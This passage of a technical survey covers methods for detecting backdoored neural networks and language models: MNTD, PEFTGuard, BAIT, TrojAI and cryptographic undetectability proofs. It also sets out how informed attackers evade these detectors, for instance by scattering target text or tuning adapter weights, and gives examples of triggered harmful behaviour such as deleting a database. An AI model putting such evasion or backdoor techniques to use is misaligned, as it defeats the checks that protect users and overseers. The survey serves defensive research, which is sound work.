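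One obstacle is that MNTD was designed for a small dataset. Shadow models trained on 1,000 images may not resemble a well-trained network however long they train. ArcGen's defender has 45% of the training data, which removes most of this difference. Yang and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 their clean shadow models averaged 89.4% accuracy and the clean target models 89.6%. They did not test whether ArcGen still works when the target models are trained differently from the shadow models. In principle, ArcGen could hide training length from the detector in the same way it hides architecture, if its discriminator had to guess the number of epochs instead of the architecture.

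**Reporting detection at a fixed false-alarm rate.** AUC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates, including those no user would accept. Two detectors with the same AUC can therefore perform very differently at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Suppose detector A scores 80% of backdoored models above every clean one, and the other 20% have scores distributed like those of clean models. Detector B scores 80% of clean models below every backdoored one, and the other 20% have scores distributed like those of backdoored models. Both have an AUC of 90%, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, A catches about 80% of backdoored models and B catches only 5%.

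Low false-alarm rates matter most when backdoors are rare. If one model in 100 is backdoored and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models, its false-alarm rate must be about 0.9% or lower for at least half of the models it flags to be backdoored. Under the same normal-distribution assumption as before, a detector with an AUC of 96.5% catches only 59% of backdoored models at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and about 37% of the models it flags are backdoored.

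Measuring such low false-positive rates takes many clean models. The original MNTD tests used 256, so a rate of 1% would mean only two or three were wrongly flagged. Yu and colleagues' detector, which inspects weights instead of outputs, wrongly flagged two of 210 clean models. That is about 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 3.4%. If one model in 100 is again backdoored, and the detector catches 97.2% of those, as they report, between 22% and 89% of the flagged models would be backdoored.

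Yang and colleagues evaluate ArcGen by AUC alone, without a threshold or a fixed false-alarm rate, so their results do not show how often it would wrongly reject a clean model. Evaluations of backdoor defences often omit this information. *SoK* (2025), a review of such evaluations, criticises researchers for reporting too little about how their defences behave when there is no attack. It also ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the test set-up.

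## What happens when the attacker knows the detector?

Most of the attackers so far made no effort to fool the detector. Xu and colleagues considered one who has MNTD's tuned queries and the weights of its meta-classifier, and found that this attacker could always evade detection. The defender could keep both secret, but Xu and colleagues also built MNTD-robust, a version meant to work even if the attacker knows everything about the method except some random numbers.

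### Drawing the classifier at random

MNTD-robust uses the same shadow models as ordinary MNTD, but never trains the meta-classifier.

1. The defender draws every weight of the meta-classifier at random from a normal distribution and keeps the weights secret.
2. With these weights fixed, the defender tunes only the queries, so that backdoored shadow models get high scores and clean ones get low scores.
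3. The defender inspects the target model as in ordinary MNTD, but with these queries and the random meta-classifier.

A random classifier can separate clean models from backdoored ones because training fits the queries to it. Ordinary MNTD trains the queries and the classifier together, whereas this version trains only the queries. Ten digit-sized queries provide 7,840 pixels to adjust.

In the earlier made-up example, the clean model's output was 1 + x and the backdoored model's was 1 + 3x, where x is a pixel's value. Suppose the randomly drawn classifier subtracts the output from 1, giving scores of −x and −3x. Raising x would now rank the backdoored model below the clean one, so tuning lowers x instead. (Pixel values can be negative because queries needn't be real images.) At x = −0.5, the clean model scores 0.5 and the backdoored one 1.5, so the untrained classifier ranks them correctly.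 The total loss has fallen from 1.39 to 1.18.

However, both scores are above zero, and a classifier with fixed weights can't shift them. Another random draw would put the scores on a different scale, so a threshold that suits one draw may not suit the next, which makes a single model even harder to judge.

The defender can redraw the meta-classifier's random weights for every inspection or every batch of models. This takes little compute because the shadow models don't depend on the meta-classifier, so the defender can reuse the same 4,096 each time. For digit classifiers, training the shadow models took about 14 hours, while fitting the ordinary meta-classifier and its queries took 125 seconds. Xu and colleagues give no separate time for MNTD-robust, but a redraw repeats only the fitting stage. Redrawing matters most for a hosted model, because its operator sees the queries as they arrive.

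### How well it held up

In the test, the attacker knew the method but not the defender's random weights. The attacker therefore drew their own random meta-classifier, tuned queries for it and prepared the backdoored models to evade it. The table gives MNTD-robust's AUC in per cent.

| Target models | Ordinary attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 99.37 | 88.54 |
| Digits, blend | 99.54 | 81.86 |
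| CIFAR-10, patch | 96.97 | 94.83 |
| CIFAR-10, blend | 84.39 | 75.60 |
| Spoken commands, patch | 96.61 | 88.86 |
| Spoken commands, blend | 91.88 | 90.45 |
| Electricity records, patch | 99.92 | 97.27 |
| Electricity records, blend | 99.97 | 88.79 |
| Film reviews, phrase | 96.81 | 94.78 |
| Average | 96.2 | 89.0 |

The informed attacker roughly tripled the share of pairs that the detector ranks in the wrong order, from about 4% to 11%. The effect is larger for a user who can tolerate few false alarms. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, as assumed earlier, a detector with an AUC of 96.2% catches about 57% of backdoored models at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while one with an AUC of 89% catches only about 28%.

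Against ordinary attackers, the random classifier beat the trained one on CIFAR-10 patches (96.97% against 91.95%) and film reviews (96.81% against 89.23%), even though training the classifier as well gives the optimisation more freedom. The trained classifier may have overfitted to the shadow models, but that wouldn't explain why the random one did worse by 11 points on CIFAR-10 blends and 8 on spoken-command blends. Xu and colleagues don't explain the pattern. They report one figure per task, so some of it could be due to chance.

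They also say that detection sometimes improves under attack, and infer that trying to evade one classifier can make a backdoor easier for another to detect. The table doesn't support this, since every score fell under attack. The improvement appears only when MNTD-robust under attack is compared with ordinary MNTD without an attack, which changes the detector as well.

The main weakness of the test is that the attacker prepared against only one classifier, which it had drawn at random itself. An attacker can draw new classifiers as easily as the defender can, and might have done better by preparing against many of them. The 89% average was measured against one particular attacker, and a more determined one could push it lower.

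The test also doesn't separate the effect of random weights from the effect of keeping the weights secret. The attacker who always evaded ordinary MNTD knew its weights, while the attacker who faced MNTD-robust did not know its weights. An ordinary trained detector with secret weights would have been a useful comparison. If it had done as well as MNTD-robust, the random weights would add little.

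### A proof that queries can fail

Randomising the detector helps only if the target model's outputs contain some sign of the backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can build a backdoor that leaves no such sign. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

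They call a backdoor black-box undetectable if, for every efficient algorithm A that can only query the model,

|Pr[A flags the backdoored model] − Pr[A flags the clean model]| ≤ a negligible amount

"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter n, which is similar to the length of a cryptographic key. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in n.

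The proof relies on digital signatures, which are strings of bits that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model gives the same answer as the original model on every input except those that contain a valid signature. A defender without the key can't feasibly forge one, so every query they can devise gets the same answer from both models.

The backdoored model therefore produces the same row of numbers as the original under MNTD, litmus patterns and the one-pixel signature. Any meta-classifier gives both the same score, so the AUC is 50%. Sending more queries doesn't help, and adding this kind of backdoor to the shadow models would only give the meta-classifier identical rows with opposite labels. Query tuning fails too. Goldwasser and colleagues show that even someone who can read the model's full description can't feasibly find an input on which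 it differs from the original.

The detectors succeeded on a different kind of backdoor. Ordinary poisoning usually changes a network's outputs even on inputs without the trigger, which is why a single noise image could expose most of Kolouri and colleagues' backdoored digit models. Without such side effects, the defender has to find the trigger itself. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers how many queries this takes when the trigger is rare. If one input in a million activates the backdoor, ten random queries have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires about three million.

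Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction is not designed to hide the signature check from someone who inspects the network, so a detector that reads weights might still find it. Their second construction withstands full inspection, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard. But they prove this only for networks with one hidden layer of random features, and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims a stronger guarantee that holds however much computing power the defender has.

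Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This is true in the sense that no detector can catch every backdoor, but the backdoors people have actually built by poisoning may still be detectable. They remark that poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", which is a reasonable but unproven guess based on Spectral Signatures, a method that needs the training data.

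### Checking inputs instead of models

Because of this result, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a different task, which it defines as a game. The defender only has to decide whether a particular input activates a backdoor, rather than judge the model as a whole.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which labels each input 0 or 1.
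2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives the wrong label on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The defender can examine the whole function they receive. Defence is possible because the attacker cannot choose the trigger, as being able to choose it would make the attack too easy.

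The defender collects labelled examples from the function, uses them to predict what label the suspicious input should have, and rejects the input if the function gives it a different label. The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension d of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. With m examples, the prediction is wrong with probability at most about d/m.

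Suppose d = 100, ε is one in a million and m = 10,000. The prediction then fails at most 1% of the time. There is also up to a 1% chance that one of the examples is an input the attacker altered. Repeating the prediction with fresh examples and taking a majority vote makes this second risk negligible.

In general, the defence becomes reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/d. A rare trigger is therefore easier to recognise when it arrives, because the rest of the function still shows what the correct answer would be. But it is also hard to find by querying, which makes the task harder for a detector that has to judge the whole model in advance.

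This guarantee does not account for computing time. Christiano and colleagues also show that any efficiently learnable class of functions can be defended efficiently. But under cryptographic assumptions stronger than the existence of one-way functions, they prove that the class of all polynomial-size circuits cannot be. Large neural networks can implement such circuits, so cryptography also limits defences that check inputs.

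### What the theory says about poisoning

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, analysed ordinary poisoning followed by standard training. They asked whether one detector could work for every possible combination of clean and poisoned data, provided the two kinds of data overlap very little. They calculated that a 10% error rate would require a training set of at least 10⁹⁴² images in MNIST's format, or 10³⁶⁹⁷ in CIFAR-10's. CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training images. The bound holds even for a detector that sees the training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data, so one that sees only the model's outputs can't do better.

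The requirement is extreme because it includes distributions of "clean" images that look nothing like digits or photographs. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific settings, but their result means that a successful detector must assume something about the data or the attacker. MNTD's assumptions come from the triggers that jumbo learning generates.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) showed that poisoning alone can't produce the secrecy that cryptographic signatures provide. When an attacker poisons only the labels of the training data, the model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. Poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

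Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules about sequences of 16 numbers. The easy rule depended on the number in one secret position, and the hard one combined all 16 numbers with secret weights. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models applied the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93%. On the hard rule, both sets of models stayed at about 50%, although the attacker's models had memorised much of their training data.

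This doesn't show that MNTD or a similar detector can find poisoned models, because Kaneko's defender tries to reconstruct the rule rather than decide whether a backdoor exists. The defender also has the model's weights and labelled examples of the trigger, and such examples may be hard to get. In a separate test, Kaneko used an existing trigger-reconstruction method to find a set of strings that all had to appear together to act as the trigger. The method worked for up to eight strings, though it usually needed more samples, and mostly failed at ten.

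The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues applies to the provider of a finished model, who controls its weights and so can install a signature check. An outsider who can only slip mislabelled examples into the training data can't do this. MNTD was designed to screen models from untrusted providers, so the proof covers its intended use.

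## Can the approach be used on large models and language models?

Most of the models tested so far were small image classifiers, which take seconds or minutes to train. MNTD requires the defender to train thousands of shadow models, so the time it needs rises in proportion to the training time of one model. For small digit classifiers, the full set of 4,096 took about 14 hours. Qiu and colleagues put the training time of a single ResNet-50 at about one hour. At that rate, 4,096 shadow models would take 171 days on one graphics card, and even 256 would take 11 days.

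Whether 171 days of shadow-model training is worthwhile depends on how many models there are to check. Xu and colleagues had in mind both marketplace operators and customers with too little data, expertise or computing power to train a good model. The training would average about 25 minutes per model for a marketplace that checked 10,000 models for one task, but a customer would need all 171 days to check a single model. Qiu and colleagues object that such a customer could more easily train the model they need, and this objection therefore gets stronger as models grow.

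Storage is also a problem with language models. Llama-2-7B, an openly available model from Meta, has about 7 billion weights and takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Storing 4,096 copies would take 57 terabytes, and query tuning would have to calculate gradients through every copy repeatedly.

ArcGen reached AUCs of about 80% to 88% on vision transformers, so size alone does not rule out output-based detection. But language models also differ from classifiers in ways that more computing power would not fix.

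### What changes with language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Xu and colleagues say that MNTD can be applied to any differentiable model that computes a vector of logits. A language model computes one, but several other parts of the method don't suit language models.

Unlike pixels, tokens cannot be changed gradually, so tuning the queries would require access to the model's embedding layer, as it did for film reviews.

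A digit classifier returns ten probabilities per query, while Llama-2-7B returns 32,000 for each token of its reply. Ten queries would therefore give 320,000 numbers for the first token alone. A meta-classifier trained on Llama-2-7B's outputs also couldn't take those of Google's Gemma-7B as input, because Gemma-7B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

A language model also has no short list of classes that a method like Neural Cleanse could check one at a time. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT*, a paper on scanning language models for backdoors, that an attacker's seven-token target sentence is one of 32,000⁷ possibilities, or about 3 × 10³¹.

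Some model services return only text, and others return only a few probabilities. When Shen and colleagues tested models through OpenAI's interface, they could see only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Oh and colleagues got poor results using top labels alone, which suggests that such limits can matter a lot.

A backdoor in an image classifier changes a label, but a backdoor in a language model can cause other kinds of behaviour. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a language model controls a database, and the trigger makes it issue a command to delete the database's contents. Other backdoors make a model abusive or persuasive on a certain subject, and the model can word such text in many ways.

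### PEFTGuard: a meta-classifier that reads weights

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, kept MNTD's idea of training a classifier on example models, but their detector inspects adapters instead of querying the model. Adapters are small sets of weights added to a language model to adapt it to a task without changing its original weights. By January 2024, users had shared more than 10,000 of them on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Example models also take much less computation to train with adapters, because the defender trains only the added weights.

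LoRA, the best-known type of adapter, changes a weight matrix W to W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is called the rank. With r = 256, B and A together contain 2.1 million numbers. PEFTGuard uses B and A to detect backdoors.

1. The defender trains some adapters on clean data and others on poisoned data.
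2. For every layer, the defender multiplies out BA for two of the matrices in the attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates tokens to each other. The product has the same size whatever the rank. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so each adapter becomes 64 matrices with over a billion numbers in total.
3. A small convolutional network learns to tell the backdoored adapters from the clean ones.

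The defender needs the adapter's weights but never runs the language model. Sun and colleagues built a collection of 13,300 adapters to test the method, PEFTGuard. For Llama-2-7B, they used triggers such as rare words, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical style. PEFTGuard classified between 98.3% and 100% of the test adapters correctly. With only 100 training adapters, it still reached 97% accuracy on one task.

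Sun and colleagues also tested MNTD, using the network's last hidden state as input instead of class probabilities. On film-review adapters for RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, MNTD had an AUC of 93.7%. On Llama-2-7B, they tested adapters that made the model give toxic replies whenever the prompt contained a sentence mentioning Manchester United. MNTD's AUC on these was 51%, while PEFTGuard made no mistakes. This is only one comparison, and Sun and colleagues invented PEFTGuard. But PEFTGuard is also a meta-classifier, so the result suggests that the problem is MNTD's use of responses to queries, not the training of a classifier on models.

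The next table shows how well PEFTGuard transferred to adapters unlike those it was trained on.

| What differs from the training adapters | Accuracy (%) | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank between 8 and 2,048 instead of 256 | 96.0 to 100 | 99.5 to 100 |
| QLoRA, LoRA+ or DoRA (variants of LoRA) instead of LoRA | 99.0 to 100 | 100 |
| AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training | 50.0 | 0 |
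| Kind of trigger, after training on one other kind | 50.0 to 95.3 | 66.2 to 98.6 |
| Kind of trigger, after modified training on three other kinds | 90.0 to 95.0 | 92.2 to 99.3 |

An AUC of 0 means that every backdoored AdaLoRA adapter scored lower than every clean one. The backdoor is easy to detect in these adapters, since a classifier trained on them reached 100%, but the signal has the opposite sign from the one PEFTGuard learned from LoRA adapters.

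With new triggers, PEFTGuard has the same threshold problem that Qiu and colleagues found in MNTD. After training on fixed sentences, it ranked adapters with the biblical-style trigger well, with an AUC of 96.5%, but its accuracy was only 64.3%. For the results in the last row, Sun and colleagues changed the training so that adapters with the same label get similar features, and averaged the weights of three classifiers.

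PEFTGuard worked on seven base models with up to 13 billion parameters, but each needed its own classifier. An existing classifier can't process a base model whose matrices are a different size. Sun and colleagues shrank the inputs to a common size and still detected backdoors well, but they leave open whether this works on a language model that wasn't in the training set.

Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains a copy of the detector on the same data and adjusts the adapter's weights to fool it. With strong adjustments, every adapter passed as clean, but the backdoor then worked on fewer than half of triggered inputs. They conclude that an attacker must give up a lot to evade detection, though their results with milder adjustments suggest a smaller sacrifice. In one such setting, 65% of the backdoored adapters passed as clean, their accuracy on clean inputs was unchanged at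 97.1%, and the attack success rate still averaged 79%.

### BAIT: searching for the attacker's text

BAIT, a scanner by Shen and colleagues, examines a model's outputs and needs no example models. It assumes that the attacker wants the model to produce one particular text, such as a slogan or a malicious command, and searches for that text instead of the trigger.

A poisoned model learns to produce the target text after the trigger, and also to predict each token of the target from the ones before it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training replies begin "We have kidnapped you" and no others do. A model that has written "We have kidnapped" will almost certainly continue with "you", even if the prompt doesn't contain the trigger.

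Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect. Let ε be the poisoned share of the training data, m the length of the target in tokens and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Let α be the average probability that the model gives to the whole target when the trigger is present, and β its average probability for the correct reply to a clean prompt. Given the first t − 1 target tokens, the average probability of the next one is at least about

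ε · α^(2t/m) / [ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

The last term in the denominator represents clean examples that happen to contain the same tokens. Dividing by the vocabulary size makes this term tiny, so ε nearly cancels out and a small amount of poison is enough. With 1% poisoning, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and a ten-token target, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step. The derivation assumes that the target never appears in clean training data, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real values can fall below the bound when it does.

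The scan has four steps.

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and add the same first token to the start of each reply.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts. If one token clearly leads, add it to every reply. If several are close, look one step ahead from each of the top five and take the one with the most confident continuation. If the probabilities are widely spread, give up on this first token.
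3. Continue until the reply ends or reaches 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. The result is the Q-score.
4. Repeat for every first token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

The second step matters because 20 prompts give only rough averages. In one backdoored model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17. BAIT chose "have" after looking ahead, because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the best continuation of "We are" had only 0.17.

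BAIT's AUC averaged 98% on 122 open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while five adapted trigger-reconstruction methods averaged between 60% and 64%. BAIT also made no mistakes on 20 larger models, some with 70 billion parameters. Using only the top 20 probabilities from OpenAI's interface, it flagged all three models that Shen and colleagues had backdoored and none of three clean ones.

BAIT has no training stage, so no architecture is "unseen" in the way it is for MNTD, and its fixed threshold can be applied to a single model. Most of the computing time goes into inspection, which took 13 minutes on average for the 122 models and between 53 and 95 minutes for the larger ones. Inspection time rises with vocabulary size because BAIT has to try each token as a first token. Llama-2-7B took about 5 minutes, while Gemma-7B, which has a larger vocabulary, took about 40.

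BAIT's main limitation is that it assumes a fixed target. If a backdoor makes a model rude or careless in varying words, there is no single text for BAIT to find. Clean models that produce standard phrases could also cause false alarms. In one test the attacker's target was a refusal to help, which BAIT recovered as "Sorry, I can't help you with that", a sentence that many harmless chatbots use. The clean model in that test scored only 0.567, but a clean model trained to refuse in fixed words might score higher. Code models may be particularly difficult, because much ordinary code is highly predictable from its first few tokens.

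An attacker who knows about BAIT can scatter pieces of the target through ordinary replies, so that the model doesn't learn to follow a piece with the rest of the target. Shen and colleagues had to alter 40% of the training data to bring the Q-score below the threshold of 0.9, and the model then kept only about two thirds of its original performance. Its Q-score was still 0.89, compared with 0.35 for the clean model, so a slightly lower threshold would have detected it.

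### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest test of backdoor detectors comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Teams submitted detectors, and the evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. The rounds began with image classifiers, moved to other kinds of model, and ended with large language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) identifies two main detection strategies, and MNTD uses neither.

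Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running it. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has reference models for comparison. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes one such detector and reports tests on TrojAI models and on models from the 2022 competition where MNTD had done badly. According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis becomes much less effective on large, complex networks, where the traces of a backdoor are statistically insignificant.

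Trigger inversion, their term for reconstructing the trigger, takes far more computation. They call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models got larger.

PEFTGuard gets near-perfect scores on models with billions of parameters despite the finding about weight analysis, probably because an adapter contains only what fine-tuning added, so the backdoor isn't mixed in with billions of unrelated weights. A defender could isolate what fine-tuning changed in a fully fine-tuned model by subtracting the original model's weights, if those are public. This wouldn't work on a model trained from scratch, because it has no original.

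Reese and colleagues report that a technique for images often fails on language, and that teams had to do significant work to move to a new domain even when the basic idea stayed the same. They also found that ordinary training can produce "natural Trojans", which an attacker can exploit much like a planted backdoor. For example, a network may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them. This is a problem for any meta-classifier, because the models labelled "clean" in its training data may have such weaknesses.

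Reese and colleagues say that large language models are an unsolved problem and make traditional detection methods obsolete. One reason is that a trigger can now be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. BAIT nevertheless had a perfect AUC in round 19 of TrojAI, which used language models. The 12 models from this round that Shen and colleagues describe all had random sentences as triggers and targets, so the result is weak evidence of how well BAIT would detect subtler attacks.

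### How far are newer scanners trigger-agnostic?

Larger models are not necessarily harder to poison. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, cites evidence that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples is enough, even for large models. The paper presents a scanner for "sleeper agents", language models that switch to harmful behaviour when a trigger appears. Such models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the scanner first extracts these from the model. It then relies on unusual patterns in the output probabilities and attention heads that occur when a trigger is present.

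The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, and it runs the model without any training. But it reads attention heads, so it suits models whose weights are public. It is also not trigger-agnostic in the way MNTD is, because it tries to recover poisoned text and observes how the model reacts to it.

| Method | What it reads | Labelled example models | Trigger-agnostic |
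|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | Outputs | Thousands in the original tests | Yes, but the defender invents triggers for training |
| PEFTGuard | Adapter weights | A few hundred per task, or 100 at some cost in accuracy | Yes, with the same reservation |
| BAIT | Output probabilities | None | Yes, but it assumes a fixed target text |
| *The Trigger in the Haystack* | Outputs and attention heads | None mentioned | No, it tries to recover poisoned examples |
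| TrojAI, weight analysis | Weights | Works best with a reference set | Yes |
| TrojAI, trigger inversion | Model's responses during a search | Not needed in principle | No |

In recent work, Wang, Zhang and colleagues also look at how a model produces the attacker's text, as BAIT does. They describe a "sequence lock", in which a backdoored model generates the target sequence with abnormally high and consistent confidence. This is close to what the Q-score measures, and it would be just as hard to find in a backdoor whose target text has no fixed wording.

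*ICLScan*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, is meant for people who can use a language model only through an online interface. It probes the model through the contents of the prompt, so it needs neither access to the weights nor a computationally intensive search for the trigger. This makes it closer to MNTD's original black-box setting than PEFTGuard is.
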